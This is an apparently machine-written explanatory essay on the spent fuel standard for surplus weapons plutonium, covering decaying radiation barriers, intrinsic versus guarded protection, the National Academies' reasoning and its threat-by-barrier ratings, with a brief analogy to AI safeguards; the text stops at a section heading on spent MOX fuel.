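# The spent fuel standard and radiation barriers that weaken over time

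## Plutonium in spent fuel and the radiation around it

Spent nuclear fuel is fuel that no longer yields enough energy to be worth keeping in a reactor. It contains plutonium, one of the two materials from which states make nuclear weapons. It also contains the radioactive remains of the atoms that split, and for decades these give off so much radiation that nobody can safely handle the fuel without shielding and remotely operated equipment. The radiation makes the plutonium hard to steal and extract, but it fades much faster than the plutonium decays.

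Two concepts in nuclear policy depend on a radiation barrier that weakens over time. Under the spent fuel standard, plutonium left over from weapons programmes should become roughly as hard to acquire, process and use in weapons as the plutonium in commercial spent fuel. Regulators call material "self-protecting" when its unshielded dose rate exceeds a threshold, usually 100 rem per hour at about one metre. A similar problem may arise in artificial intelligence (AI), where safeguards against the harmful use of a model can weaken as methods of attack improve and computing gets cheaper.

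### How a reactor makes plutonium

Almost all commercial reactor fuel in the United States is made from pellets of uranium dioxide about a centimetre across. Manufacturers load the pellets into metal tubes about four metres long and bundle the tubes into a square fuel assembly, which weighs between 275 and 685 kilograms. A reactor core holds a few hundred assemblies. A new assembly is fairly harmless, and workers can move it with a crane in open air without shielding, according to a committee on spent fuel storage at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Once the assembly has been used in a reactor, workers cannot safely move it without shielding.

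The uranium in a new assembly consists of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Between 3 and 5 percent is uranium-235, and the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, or fission, which releases energy and more neutrons that keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 tends to absorb a neutron instead of splitting, and then decays quickly into plutonium-239. Some of this plutonium also fissions and adds to the reactor's output, while some absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes such as plutonium-240 and plutonium-241.

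Each fission of uranium or plutonium leaves behind two fragments, or occasionally three. These fission products are intensely radioactive. They build up in the same pellets as the plutonium, and the same supply of neutrons produces both, so a power reactor cannot make one without the other. The radiation barrier around civilian plutonium is a by-product of generating electricity rather than a deliberate design.

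The operator removes the assembly after roughly four and a half to six years. The heat and radiation it then gives off depend mainly on its burn-up and cooling time. Burn-up is the energy the fuel released per unit of mass, which rises with the number of fissions and hence with the amount of fission products. Cooling time is the time since the fuel left the reactor.

Burn-up also affects the isotopic mixture of the plutonium. A state that wants plutonium for weapons removes the fuel early, before the heavier isotopes accumulate, and gets "weapons-grade" material that is about 93 percent plutonium-239. Power companies leave the fuel in longer because it is more economical, and the resulting "reactor-grade" plutonium is typically only about 60 percent plutonium-239. The National Academy of Sciences, in *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994), concluded that reactor-grade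 plutonium is also usable in weapons. The isotopic mixture therefore does little to keep spent fuel safe. The Academy judged that the two grades differ little in risk once separated from the fuel, and that separated plutonium of any grade poses a much greater risk than plutonium still embedded among fission products.

### Why separated plutonium is the concern

The National Academy of Sciences ranked access to material as a greater obstacle for a would-be nuclear state or group than access to knowledge or technology. Several kilograms of plutonium are enough for a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities around the world, sets 8 kilograms as the "significant quantity" whose disappearance its inspectors should be able to detect in good time. In the early 1990s, the world's reactors were adding 60 to 70 tons of plutonium to civilian stocks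 each year. Most of it stayed in spent fuel, but some countries had by then separated about 130 tons for reuse as reactor fuel, and 80 to 90 tons of that was in storage.

The owner of highly enriched uranium, the other weapons material, can blend it with ordinary uranium-238 until it can no longer sustain a nuclear explosion, and reversing the blend requires enrichment technology that few possess. No practical dilution of plutonium with its own isotopes makes it useless for weapons. Mixing it with a different element, as in fresh reactor fuel, helps little because ordinary chemical processing can separate the two. Fission products are harder to deal with because, as long as they are highly radioactive, they force anyone who wants the plutonium to work behind shielding and at a distance, although they do not make it any less suitable for a weapon.

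Plutonium in spent fuel is slower and harder to turn into a weapon than plutonium metal, but how much so depends a good deal on who is trying. An IAEA advisory group estimated that a state would need seven to ten days to make a weapon from plutonium metal, and one to three months from plutonium in spent fuel. These are rough planning figures for inspectors, and the Academy's committee thought that the work on spent fuel would probably take longer in practice, at least for a country that had never done it before. The committee considered the barrier effectively nil for a country with an established industry for reprocessing, which is the separation of plutonium from spent fuel.

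### Dose, dose rate and half-life

Radiation harms people by depositing energy in the body. The absorbed dose is the energy deposited per kilogram of tissue, and its unit is the gray: one gray equals one joule per kilogram, or 100 of the older unit, the rad. Equal amounts of energy do not always do equal harm, though. As the NRC explains in *Measuring Radiation* (the NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors), alpha and neutron radiation damage the body more than gamma rays do. Regulators therefore multiply the absorbed dose by a quality factor to get the dose equivalent:

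dose equivalent (sieverts) = absorbed dose (grays) × quality factor

One sievert equals 100 rem, the older unit that American documents still use. *Units of radiation dose*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the quality factors as 1 for gamma rays, 10 for neutrons of unknown energy and 20 for alpha particles. Most of the dose from spent fuel at a distance comes from gamma rays, for which one gray equals one sievert, or 100 rem.

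The dose rate is the dose a person receives per unit of time, so someone who stands for half an hour in a field of 100 rem per hour (one sievert per hour) receives a total dose of 50 rem. Dose rates fall with distance from the source, so a figure means very little without a distance. For an assembly fifteen years out of the reactor, the National Academy of Sciences gave a dose rate of more than 2,000 rad per hour at one metre from its centre and about a tenth of that at five metres.

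A lethal dose of radiation is usually defined as one that would kill half of an exposed population within 30 days. The NRC, in its glossary entry *Lethal dose (LD)*, puts it at 400 to 450 rem received over a very short period. Other official documents round it up to 500 rem, and about 450 rem (4.5 sieverts) is a reasonable working value. The NRC also reports that the dose rate at the surface of a typical assembly still exceeds 10,000 rem per hour ten years after it left the reactor. At that rate, a person would receive a lethal dose in less than three minutes. At 100 rem per hour it would take four and a half hours, although this comparison is looser because the lethal figure assumes a dose received all at once. Death within 30 days also does not mean immediate collapse, so the lethal dose is a better measure of how dangerous the material is than of whether the danger would stop someone who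 accepted it or did not know of it.

Radioactivity declines because each decay uses up an unstable nucleus. The half-life of an isotope is the time in which half of its nuclei decay. After a time *t*, the fraction that remains of an isotope with half-life *T* is

fraction remaining = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

Fission products have very different half-lives. Iodine-131, with a half-life of about eight days, is almost gone within months of discharge. Caesium-137, with a half-life of 30.2 years, lasts long enough to supply much of the penetrating radiation from fuel that is decades old. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. After a century, about a tenth of the caesium-137 remains, compared with more than 99 percent of the plutonium-239. The decline of a whole assembly's dose rate is more complicated because many isotopes contribute to it, but the basic problem is that the radiation barrier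 decays over a few human generations while the amount of plutonium hardly changes.

### Barriers in the fuel and barriers around it

Radiation is only one of the barriers that keep an outsider from obtaining the plutonium in a spent fuel assembly. The assembly is long and heavy, and plutonium is a small part of its mass, so an outsider would have to take and process a great deal of other material to obtain a given quantity. They would also have to chemically separate the plutonium from uranium and fission products. The assembly usually sits in a pool of water or a massive cask, inside a building, on a fenced site with alarms and guards.

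The National Academies' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium*, published in 2000, sorts these obstacles into two groups. Intrinsic barriers belong to the material or item itself. The report defines the item as the smallest plutonium-bearing object that someone could remove whole from a store or a transport vehicle, without cutting it up or otherwise processing it to a degree impractical for anyone but the state that owns it. For ordinary spent fuel, this is the assembly, and its mass, dilution, chemistry and radiation are all intrinsic barriers. The vault, fence, alarms and guards are engineered and institutional barriers, which people add around the material and have to maintain.

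The panel did not count the cask as part of what makes spent fuel hard to take. Casks are large, heavy and made to withstand accidents, but the panel judged that an ordinary one would not delay a capable intruder for long. It allowed that someone might build a cask so much harder to open that the cask and its contents together would deserve a separate assessment.

The National Academies panel gave several reasons for distinguishing intrinsic barriers from engineered and institutional ones, rather than judging only the total protection. If guards and vaults could make up for weak intrinsic barriers, even ingots of pure plutonium or intact nuclear weapon cores would pass any test, given a strong enough vault and good enough guards. The panel also doubted that engineered and institutional barriers were as reliable as intrinsic ones, or that a state could demonstrate their reliability to others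 equally well, and it considered them weaker in Russia than in the United States. Finally, a state's own guards do very little to prevent that state from taking its plutonium back. This last reason seems the most persuasive, because it would hold even if every guard force were excellent.

Still, the panel held that spent fuel needs engineered and institutional protection as well as intrinsic barriers, and that society should plan to strengthen this protection as the radiation weakens and the technology for handling such fuel becomes more common. Intrinsic barriers are attractive because they need no budget or staff, but radiation is the only one that weakens at a rate nobody can change.

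### Two meanings of "safeguards"

The IAEA uses "safeguards" for the part of this outer layer that consists of accounting and inspection, which detect missing material early enough for others to respond. The National Academy of Sciences compared safeguards to a bank audit, in which the operator of a facility supplies the records and an inspector independently checks some of them. International safeguards are meant to detect diversion, in which a state removes its own material for weapons. Fences and guards, which prevent theft by others, come under "security" or "physical protection". American officials often use "safeguards" for both kinds of measures, which can cause confusion.

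In AI, a safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from being used for harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its output. It is closer to a nuclear barrier than to a nuclear safeguard, because it is meant to prevent misuse, whereas IAEA inspectors are there to notice and report it.

### The surplus of the early 1990s

The question of how well spent fuel protects its plutonium became urgent because dismantling nuclear weapons left plutonium without that protection. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and Russia agreed in two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties to cut their long-range nuclear forces. The American strategic stockpile was to fall from just over 12,500 weapons in early 1991 to 3,500 after the turn of the century, and the Russian one from more than 10,500 to 3,500 or fewer. Presidents Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin also pledged large cuts in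 shorter-range weapons. The treaties did not require either country to dismantle the retired warheads, but both were already doing so, the United States at a rate of somewhat under 2,000 a year.

In March 1992 the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), a standing committee of the National Academy of Sciences, held talks with a counterpart group from the Russian Academy of Sciences. After a briefing on these talks, Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's National Security Adviser, asked CISAC for a full study of what to do with the plutonium. The Clinton administration confirmed the request in January 1993. CISAC published its main report, the National Academy of Sciences study already mentioned, in 1994.

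The amount of plutonium in each weapon was secret, so the committee used a planning figure of 4 kilograms. The United States expected to retire as many as 15,000 weapons within a decade, which would yield about 60 tons of plutonium. An American defence official had given a figure of 18,000 weapons for Russia, or more than 70 tons. Each country would probably keep some of this plutonium in reserve, so the committee estimated a likely surplus of 50 tons or more in each.

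The committee saw three dangers in that surplus. Either state could put the material back into its arsenal. Thieves could take it for another state or for a group, a serious worry while the institutions that had guarded Soviet plutonium were under severe economic and political strain. Even the possibility that the two powers were keeping the option to rearm could make other countries less willing to support arms control. Leaving the plutonium in guarded stores would be cheap and safe for some decades, and the committee accepted that storage had to come first. But stored weapons components have almost no intrinsic barriers, and the committee argued that their security would last only as long as the political arrangements around them.

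Highly enriched uranium was again easier to deal with. The United States agreed to buy 500 tons of it from Russia, diluted for use as ordinary reactor fuel, for $11.9 billion over twenty years. Turning plutonium into fuel, by contrast, costs so much that even if the plutonium were free, the fuel would have cost power companies more than fuel made from purchased uranium. The committee therefore treated disposition, the conversion of surplus plutonium into a form meant to keep it out of weapons, as an expense the two countries should pay for the sake of security.

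The two most promising methods looked to be using the plutonium once in a power reactor as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and sealing it in glass with highly radioactive waste from earlier weapons production. In June 2000, according to the National Academies panel, the two governments agreed to dispose of 34 tons each. Russia chose MOX for all of its plutonium, while the United States assigned 25.5 tons to MOX and 8.5 tons to immobilisation with waste. Both methods surround the plutonium with fission products, as normal reactor operation does with the plutonium in spent fuel. Before choosing between them, the governments needed a way to judge how much of a barrier was enough.

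## The spent fuel standard

CISAC compared the surplus with plutonium already in civilian hands, and its 1994 report proposed two standards. A "stored weapons standard" would apply during dismantlement, storage and processing, when the plutonium should have, as far as practicable, the same security and accounting as an intact nuclear weapon. The spent fuel standard would apply to the plutonium's final form. The National Academy of Sciences wrote that disposition should make the plutonium "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the much larger and still growing quantity in civilian spent fuel.

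### The formulations of 1994, 1995 and 2000

"Inaccessible" could mean several things, and a 1995 companion volume was more explicit. *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, the central chapter of the National Academy of Sciences panel's 2000 report, quotes its explanation that the standard implies no specific combination of radiation barrier, isotopic mixture and dilution. Overall, the surplus plutonium should end up "roughly as difficult to acquire, process, and use" as the plutonium in commercial spent fuel.

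A product can therefore differ a lot from spent fuel and still meet the standard. The 1995 volume accepted a glass log whose radiation barrier was about a third as strong as that of a fuel assembly when both were thirty years old. The log was about three times as heavy, held about the same amount of plutonium and would be roughly as hard to process. Its plutonium would still be weapons-grade, which the volume did not treat as decisive.

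In autumn 1998 a new panel began work at the request of the US Department of Energy, which ran the American disposition programme. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Charge to the Panel*, its task was to "amplify and clarify" the standard. The panel kept the 1995 wording but stated the standard's purpose more precisely. The standard sets how much resistance to theft and reuse the final product should provide through its own properties. It does not measure the plutonium's overall protection, which also depends on where the product is and who guards it.

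By then the standard was official policy. The Department of Energy adopted it first, and the United States and Russia later agreed on it with the approval of the G-8, according to *Confronting the Paradox in Plutonium Policies* in Issues in Science and Technology. The US-Russian Independent Scientific Commission's *Interim Report* (1996) used it as the target for both MOX fuel and glass. Some official wording was stricter than the original. In *Plutonium Immobilization Form Evaluation* (1998), specialists in the American immobilisation programme took the standard to mean making plutonium "as unattractive and inaccessible" as the plutonium left in spent fuel. A Belfer Center summary of the American programme has "no more accessible and attractive". Both versions omit the word "roughly". Without it, it is hard to see how the 1995 volume could have accepted a log with a third of the radiation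 barrier.

### The argument for a relative benchmark

The standard is based on an argument about added risk, not on an absolute level of safety for plutonium. The argument has two premises and two conclusions.

*Long-Term Disposition*, the chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' 1994 report that compares methods, argues that spent fuel is hard to exploit because of its radiation, its isotopic mixture and its dilution, with plutonium making up only about 1 percent of the weight. The committee held that dilution alone could not match the three combined. It also rejected "spiking", in which plutonium spends only a few months in a reactor and gains a radiation barrier too weak for the long term.

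Spent fuel is not especially secure by this account, and later work was even less reassuring. *An Analysis of Plutonium Immobilization Versus the "Spent Fuel Standard"* (Gray and McKibben, 1998) summarised the findings of a red team led by Sandia National Laboratory, a group that looks for weaknesses by thinking as an adversary would. The team concluded that the intrinsic barriers of spent fuel could not stop a sufficiently dedicated adversary with modest resources. The premise still holds if it means only that spent fuel is much harder to exploit than separated plutonium. That is enough for the argument, because if the plutonium in spent fuel were as easy to use as plutonium metal, the metal would meet the standard without treatment.

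The other premise is that civilian spent fuel contains far more plutonium than the surplus. Gray and McKibben expected about 100 tons to leave the American and Russian weapons stockpiles by 2005, and estimated the plutonium from commercial reactors at 1,200 to 1,600 tons by 2000. The world's reactors were adding 60 to 70 tons a year, so the surplus equaled less than two years of growth. The difference was still large in 2017, when *Spent Power Reactor Fuel*, a set of slides that draws on Department of Energy data, put the plutonium in American spent fuel alone at about 700 tons.

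These premises imply that making the surplus as hard to obtain as spent fuel would remove most of the risk peculiar to it, because someone who wanted plutonium would have no particular reason to seek out the former weapons material. If we assume, very crudely, that risk is proportional to the amount of equally accessible plutonium, adding 100 tons to a civilian stock of 1,200 to 1,600 tons would raise the risk by 6 to 8 percent. In the committee's view, leaving the surplus more accessible than spent fuel would create a unique safeguards problem that would last indefinitely.

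The second conclusion is that exceeding the spent fuel standard gains little unless governments treat the civilian stock in the same way. In the same crude model, eliminating the surplus completely could remove only those last 6 to 8 percent. The real benefit may be smaller, because a few kilograms are enough for a weapon and so much other plutonium of the same kind would remain.

The costs of going further, by contrast, would be very high. The committee considered three ways of putting plutonium almost completely beyond human reach:

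- **Launching it into space.** Disposing of 50 tons would require lifting more than 1,000 tons into low orbit, at a cost of over $10 billion before any development or licensing. A failed launch could scatter plutonium in the atmosphere or drop it where others might find it.
- **Diluting it in the ocean.** This would be cheap, but some seafood species concentrate plutonium. Allowing for that, the committee calculated that meeting American dose limits would take more than 100 million cubic kilometres of water, over three times the volume of the oceans' mixed surface layer.
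- **Destroying it by repeated recycling in reactors.** The committee took a hypothetical system that consumes 5 percent of the remaining plutonium each year. Since 0.95 to the power of 90 is about 0.01, the system would need some 90 years to destroy 99 percent, and losses during reprocessing might keep it from ever reaching that figure.

Extending any of these to civilian plutonium would be even harder. Spent fuel weighs roughly a hundred times as much as the plutonium in it, so governments would have to dispose of all that extra material or reprocess the fuel on an unprecedented scale.

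One possible objection to this reasoning is that civilian programmes also held 80 to 90 tons of separated plutonium in the early 1990s, which was much easier to use than spent fuel. If the surplus need only match plutonium that already exists, it could match this separated stock and be left as it is. The panel partly accepted this objection. It expected separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium to remain more attractive targets for some years, and thought nobody was likely to go after treated plutonium until those easier sources had become much scarcer.

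One answer is quantity. The separated civilian stock was about as large as the expected surplus, so leaving the surplus in a similar form would have roughly doubled the most dangerous category of civilian and surplus material. Putting it into spent fuel would add only a few percent to the much larger amount already there. This argument would be weaker if the separated civilian stock grew to several times the surplus. The panel's own answer was about timing. Disposition takes decades, during which governments might reduce the more accessible stocks, and starting early would show that the two countries intended their arms reductions to last.

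### A floor and a ceiling

The two conclusions set a lower and an upper limit on what disposition should achieve. *Long-Term Disposition* sets the lower limit by calling for a product "at least as inaccessible" as spent fuel. The upper limit comes from the committee's view that governments should not accept substantial extra cost, complexity, risk or delay to make the surplus plutonium alone less accessible than that.

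Delay may be the best reason for the ceiling, because until disposition is complete, some of the plutonium remains in a form that is much easier to use. Holdren, Ahearne, Garwin and colleagues (1996), in *Excess weapons plutonium*, a reply to critics by members of the Academy's studies, argued for transforming the plutonium as quickly as possible. A more resistant product also usually requires more handling and processing, and each step adds a chance of theft or loss. The panel therefore asked whether the added resistance would justify the additional risk during disposition. A somewhat less resistant product available in ten years could be safer overall than a more resistant one available in twenty.

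The ceiling allows improvements on spent fuel when they cost little. The committee did not consider the current state of civilian spent fuel acceptable in the long run. It wanted further steps to reduce the risk from all of the world's plutonium, and thought elimination might eventually play a part. But it opposed delaying the treatment of 100 tons to reach a level of safety that the other 1,000 tons or more did not have.

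The panel described the standard as necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because the former weapons plutonium would otherwise add significantly to the risk from ordinary spent fuel. It is insufficient partly because ordinary spent fuel, the benchmark, is itself unsafe without guards, and the panel wanted governments to strengthen the guarding as the fuel ages. A product can also meet the standard even if the plutonium was poorly protected during processing, so the committee wanted the stored weapons standard to cover the earlier stages.

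A well-protected process that ends in a good product might still be the wrong choice for other reasons, such as cost, worker safety, environmental damage or public opposition. The panel also warned that disposition should not distract from more basic tasks, such as dismantling warheads, taking inventories and guarding stored material. The spent fuel standard is therefore best understood as a test that any disposition method must pass, with most of the comparison between methods still to be done afterward.

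### Credit for guards and vaults

The panel counted only intrinsic barriers towards the standard, and not everyone accepted its account. It cited comments on its interim report that the immobilisation team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had sent in October 1999. There is a reasonable case for counting guards and vaults as well. The panel itself agreed that overall resistance to theft and reuse depends on both intrinsic and added barriers, and overall resistance is presumably what governments care about. On this view, a product with a weaker radiation barrier could still meet the standard if it were kept in a stronger vault.

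The panel replied that, on that view, even intact weapon cores, known as pits, would meet the standard if the vault were strong enough. The standard would then not require disposition at all.

The panel also pointed out that the United States would never regard indefinite storage of pits in Russia as adequate, however secure, because Russia could put them back into weapons. Other countries would not take such storage, in Russia or in the United States, as evidence of good intentions either. These objections seem stronger than the reductio, because they apply even if someone accepts its consequence that pits in a good enough vault are safe.

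The 1994 committee had rejected indefinite storage for similar reasons. It said continued storage might mean that a government thought processing too risky, was waiting for better methods, had failed to decide, or wanted to be able to rearm quickly. Other governments would find it difficult to tell which was true.

If theft is the only concern, the intrinsic-only rule is harder to defend, since a good vault makes theft less likely. Bunn and Holdren (1997), in *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium in the United States*, argued that no security measures would remove the risk while material remained in a form and place that allowed a quick return to weapons use, because politics could change and security could collapse. Both had worked on the 1994 study, Matthew Bunn as its director and John Holdren as chair of CISAC. Their argument was persuasive for Russia in the 1990s. For a stable country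 with well-funded guards, its strength depends on how far ahead one looks, and disposition is meant to last a very long time.

The rule is also hard to apply to burial. The 1994 report named deep boreholes, whose main barrier is the surrounding rock, as a third option that might prove as attractive as MOX fuel or glass. The committee also expected that burial in a geologic repository would eventually have to make up for the declining radiation of spent fuel. Yet the 2000 panel assessed an item by the properties it would have once someone had removed it from its repository, so depth would seem not to count. According to Gray and McKibben, the Sandia red team thought that sealing plutonium in a repository would make recovery so slow and visible that guarding could be greatly relaxed. The rule may be too strict here, because the panel's reasons for excluding guards and alarms apply much less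 well to rock, which does not have to be paid or follow a government's orders.

### The age of the reference fuel

Spent fuel is a changing benchmark because its radiation barrier weakens every year. A footnote to the standard's definition says that the accessibility of plutonium in spent fuel varies a good deal and increases with time. It bases the comparison on the period in which most of the surplus would undergo final processing, "say, between 2000 and 2030". More than 1,000 tons of civilian plutonium was expected to be in spent fuel by then, some of it fresh from the reactor and some several decades old. The reference is fuel from the middle of this range, 20 to 30 years old.

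The choice seems sensible because fresh fuel would have set a level of radiation that much of the civilian stock could not match, and the oldest fuel would have allowed a much weaker product. The dose rate also varies fairly little across the range. The National Academies panel noted that caesium-137, with its half-life of about 30 years, dominates the gamma dose between 5 and 100 years after discharge. The dose rate of an assembly aged 30 is therefore about (1/2)^(10/30), or 79 percent, of what it was at age 20.

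The footnote does not cover the years after 2030. The 1995 volume of the National Academy of Sciences presented the standard as a goal for disposition "in the next few decades", which suggests that it was not meant as a permanent rule. There are at least two ways to extend the standard. The reference age could remain at 20 to 30 years, or it could change with the age of fuel in the middle of the civilian stock.

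If reactors discharged the same amount of fuel every year from 1970 onward, the median age of the stock would be 30 years in 2030 and 45 years in 2060. If all reactors stopped in 2030, the median age in 2060 would be 60 years. By the caesium rule, 45-year-old fuel has about 63 percent of the dose rate of comparable 25-year-old fuel, and 60-year-old fuel has about 45 percent. Real discharges have been less even, but the median age would still rise unless reactors began to produce spent fuel much faster.

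A reference fixed at 20 to 30 years would keep the required level of radiation from falling. But plutonium treated in 2060 would then need a stronger radiation barrier than most civilian plutonium had, and by the argument for the ceiling, that effort would gain little. A moving reference seems more faithful to the original reasoning, because the footnote tied the reference to conditions at the time of processing. However, the standard would then become easier to meet as the radiation offered less protection, so meeting it would show little about whether the plutonium was safe.

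The same problem affects plutonium that has already been through disposition. If a product matched 25-year-old spent fuel in 2025, the dose rates of both would fall by about half by 2055. The two would remain comparable, but both would be easier to handle. If reactors continued to discharge new fuel, the product would also become older than the typical civilian assembly. A great deal of civilian fuel would still be the same age, so the former weapons plutonium would add little to the total risk, though that total could be much higher than in 2025.

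### A stricter rule on isotopes

Some critics thought the standard too lenient because it allows plutonium to remain weapons-grade. Irradiation as MOX fuel changes the isotopic mixture, whereas immobilisation in glass or ceramic leaves it largely unchanged. In an unpublished letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, DeVolpi proposed putting all weapons plutonium through reactors, which he called "isotopic demilitarization", and reserving immobilisation for spent reactor fuel. He reasoned that immobilising spent fuel would meet the concern of the professors he was answering, who considered reactor-grade plutonium usable in weapons.

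The objection had more political weight in Russia. Bunn reported in *The Case for a Dual-Track Approach* (1997) that Russians in particular charged that an American programme based on immobilisation would amount to storing a strategic reserve in another form. Recovered weapons-grade plutonium could be used with high confidence in existing, tested designs, while reactor-grade plutonium could not, at least without new tests. Russia would meanwhile be making its own plutonium reactor-grade, and Bunn doubted that it would support such an unequal arrangement for thirty years.

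The panel replied that states and groups can make effective weapons from reactor-grade plutonium, so changing the isotopic mixture cannot be the deciding test. It agreed that the mixture matters somewhat to a state that wants to reuse existing designs, but thought it would matter little to a terrorist group, which could tolerate a less predictable weapon. It therefore gave isotopic composition some weight, but less than properties such as plutonium concentration and the difficulty of separating the plutonium. *Plutonium Immobilization Form Evaluation* likewise treats isotopic composition as secondary.

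The critics were right about the threat that the owner would rebuild its old arsenal, but their rule would have done little about other threats. Even here, the panel noted that both countries would probably keep enough weapons and reserve material to have little reason to recover the treated plutonium. But disposition is also meant to reassure a suspicious rival, and the 1994 committee had said that neither country's surplus should end up much more accessible than the other's. Bunn thought immobilised plutonium would be as difficult and unattractive to recover as plutonium in spent MOX fuel, and he wanted the American government to say so forcefully. He also favoured converting part of the plutonium to MOX because that would send the clearest signal.

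Other critics feared, conversely, that reading the standard too strictly, on isotopes or anything else, would delay disposition in one or both countries and so increase the danger the standard was supposed to reduce.

### A numerical rule

Much of this disagreement came from the word "roughly", so numerical limits were a natural request. They would have specified how much more plutonium than ordinary spent fuel a spent MOX assembly could contain without failing the standard, and how much smaller and less radioactive it could be. A formula would have let the Department of Energy design a product knowing in advance whether it would pass.

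Gray and McKibben showed what a partial formula might look like. They scored several materials on nine measures of how complicated a plant for recovering the plutonium would have to be, and combined the results in a weighted sum:

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ / *y*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of measure *i*, *x*ᵢ is the material's value on that measure, and *y*ᵢ is the highest value among the materials. The weights add up to 100, so a material that was the most difficult on every measure would score 100. Plutonium in ceramic scored 99 and plutonium in glass scored 62, both surrounded by radioactive glass. Spent fuel scored 58. The two authors concluded that the glass version met the standard and the ceramic version exceeded it.

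These scores are less decisive than they look. They cover only the difficulty of processing the material and leave out the difficulty of removing it. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and spent fuel and the glass version are close enough that different weights might reverse their order. The Sandia red team, which considered a wider range of factors, had earlier found that the intrinsic barriers of the immobilised forms were somewhat weaker than the standard implied, because these forms diluted the plutonium less and kept it apart from the fission products. The team thought that designers could probably correct this, and the programme later made some changes, so the two assessments do not directly contradict each other. But they show how much the verdict can depend on which factors are measured. Gray and McKibben themselves wrote that resistance to proliferation is not a measurable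 quantity, and called the standard "a very broad target area".

The 2000 panel decided that a formula for the whole standard would be very difficult to construct and doubted that one would be desirable. Many properties matter, and their importance depends on whether the main threat is the owner, another state or a terrorist group. Spent fuel varies widely in type, burn-up and age, so there is no single set of values to match. Strength in one property can offset weakness in another. A formula based only on the final product would also leave out any time spent closing a small gap, while the plutonium remains in a more dangerous form.

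The panel chose instead to compare each product with typical spent fuel, barrier by barrier, and to rate the importance of each barrier against each threat as zero, low, moderate or high. Experienced people would then decide, in the panel's words, "How close to spent fuel is close enough?" The drawback is that a government cannot be sure a design will pass until the experts have examined it, and equally competent experts may disagree. But a numerical threshold would have required the same judgements about weights and threats, made earlier and with less information about the product.

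## Testing plutonium forms against the standard

A barrier that stops one adversary may hardly slow another, so the 2000 panel began by asking who might want the treated plutonium. It described three threats. In one, "host-nation breakout", the country that owns the plutonium recovers it for its own arsenal. That country would want several hundred kilograms or more, and would have well-equipped plants and free access to the material. It would worry about discovery only if it was acting in secret.

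In "theft for a proliferant state", thieves or insiders take tens of kilograms of plutonium, or perhaps one or two hundred, for a government that wants nuclear weapons and has moderate technical skill. In "theft for a subnational group", such as a terrorist organisation, enough plutonium for one weapon could suffice. The group would probably be less skilled than a state and less demanding about how well the weapon worked, and discovery at any stage would almost certainly end the attempt. The National Academy of Sciences panel gave the three threats equal weight because it expected different threats to be the most worrying at different times and in different circumstances.

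### Eleven barriers

The panel then listed eleven intrinsic barriers and rated how important each one is against each threat. Where it gave a range, the importance depends on circumstances, such as whether the host nation acts openly or in secret. The last column of the table is a rough total that was not part of the panel's work. It is the sum of the three ratings, with zero counted as 0, low as 1, moderate as 2, high as 3, and each range as its midpoint.

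| Barrier | Host-nation breakout | Theft for a state | Theft for a subnational group | Sum (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking the plutonium* | | | | |
| Mass and bulk of the item | Zero to low | Moderate | Moderate | 4.5 |
| Low concentration of plutonium | Zero to low | High | High | 6.5 |
| Radiation hazard to those who take it | Low | Moderate | Moderate | 5 |
| Difficulty of reducing mass and radiation on site | Zero to low | High | High | 6.5 |
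| Heat, radiation and chemical traces that aid detection | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | 6 |
| *Separating the plutonium* | | | | |
| Difficulty of taking the item apart | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate | 4.5 |
| Difficulty of the chemical processing | Low | Moderate to high | High | 6.5 |
| Quantity of material to process | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | High | 7 |
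| Hazards to those who process it | Low | Moderate | Moderate | 5 |
| Traces that aid detection of processing | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | High | 6.5 |
| *Using the plutonium* | | | | |
| Isotopic mixture | Moderate | Moderate | Low | 5 |

Concentration is rated so important for resisting theft because it affects how many people and how much equipment thieves would need, how long they would take, and how likely someone would be to notice.

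The panel's rating for radiation is surprisingly modest, given how much of the case for spent fuel seems to depend on it. The panel rated radiation low against breakout because a host nation has shielding and remote-handling equipment. It rated radiation "moderate" rather than "high" against theft because even the strongest fields considered would not immediately incapacitate thieves who took modest precautions. Many thieves, or the people who sent them, might also care little about the dose, either from ignorance or because they accepted the risk for a large reward.

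The panel concluded that plutonium concentration, the difficulty of separation (on site and later) and detectability should count most towards compliance. It placed radiation, along with mass and isotopic mixture, in a second group that deserved "somewhat smaller but still significant weight". The sums in the table divide the barriers the same way, with six at 6 or more and the other five at 5 or less.

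This ranking depends on treating the threats as equal. Against open breakout by the host nation, isotopic mixture is the only barrier that rates above low. Someone worried mainly about Russia or the United States rebuilding its arsenal would therefore have good reason to rank the barriers differently.

### The fuel used for comparison

The National Academies' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard* (Pu is plutonium) compares products with a "typical" spent fuel assembly as they would be in 2020. Fuel discharged in 1990 would then be 30 years old, about the middle of the American age range, and plutonium treated in 2010 would have been in its final form for ten years. The panel chose a reference fuel with a burn-up of 33,000 megawatt-days per ton of the uranium it originally contained.

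The reference assemblies came from two kinds of light-water reactor, the type that produces nearly all American nuclear power. The pressurised-water reactor assembly weighs about 670 kilograms, contains about 6 kilograms of plutonium and gives a dose of 800 rem per hour at one metre from its surface. The boiling-water reactor assembly weighs about 250 kilograms, contains 2.5 kilograms of plutonium and gives 500 rem per hour.

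Those dose rates agree fairly well with the results of Gray and McKibben, who reported 1,400 and 640 rem per hour for the two types at ten years of age. Another 20 years of caesium decay would lower these to about 880 and 400 rem per hour, within about a quarter of the panel's figures.

When caesium-137 dominates the radiation fields of both the ten-year-old product and the 30-year-old fuel, the fields fall at the same rate. The ratio between them in 2020 would therefore stay roughly the same for decades, although the difference in age may seem to favour the product.

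### Spent MOX fuel

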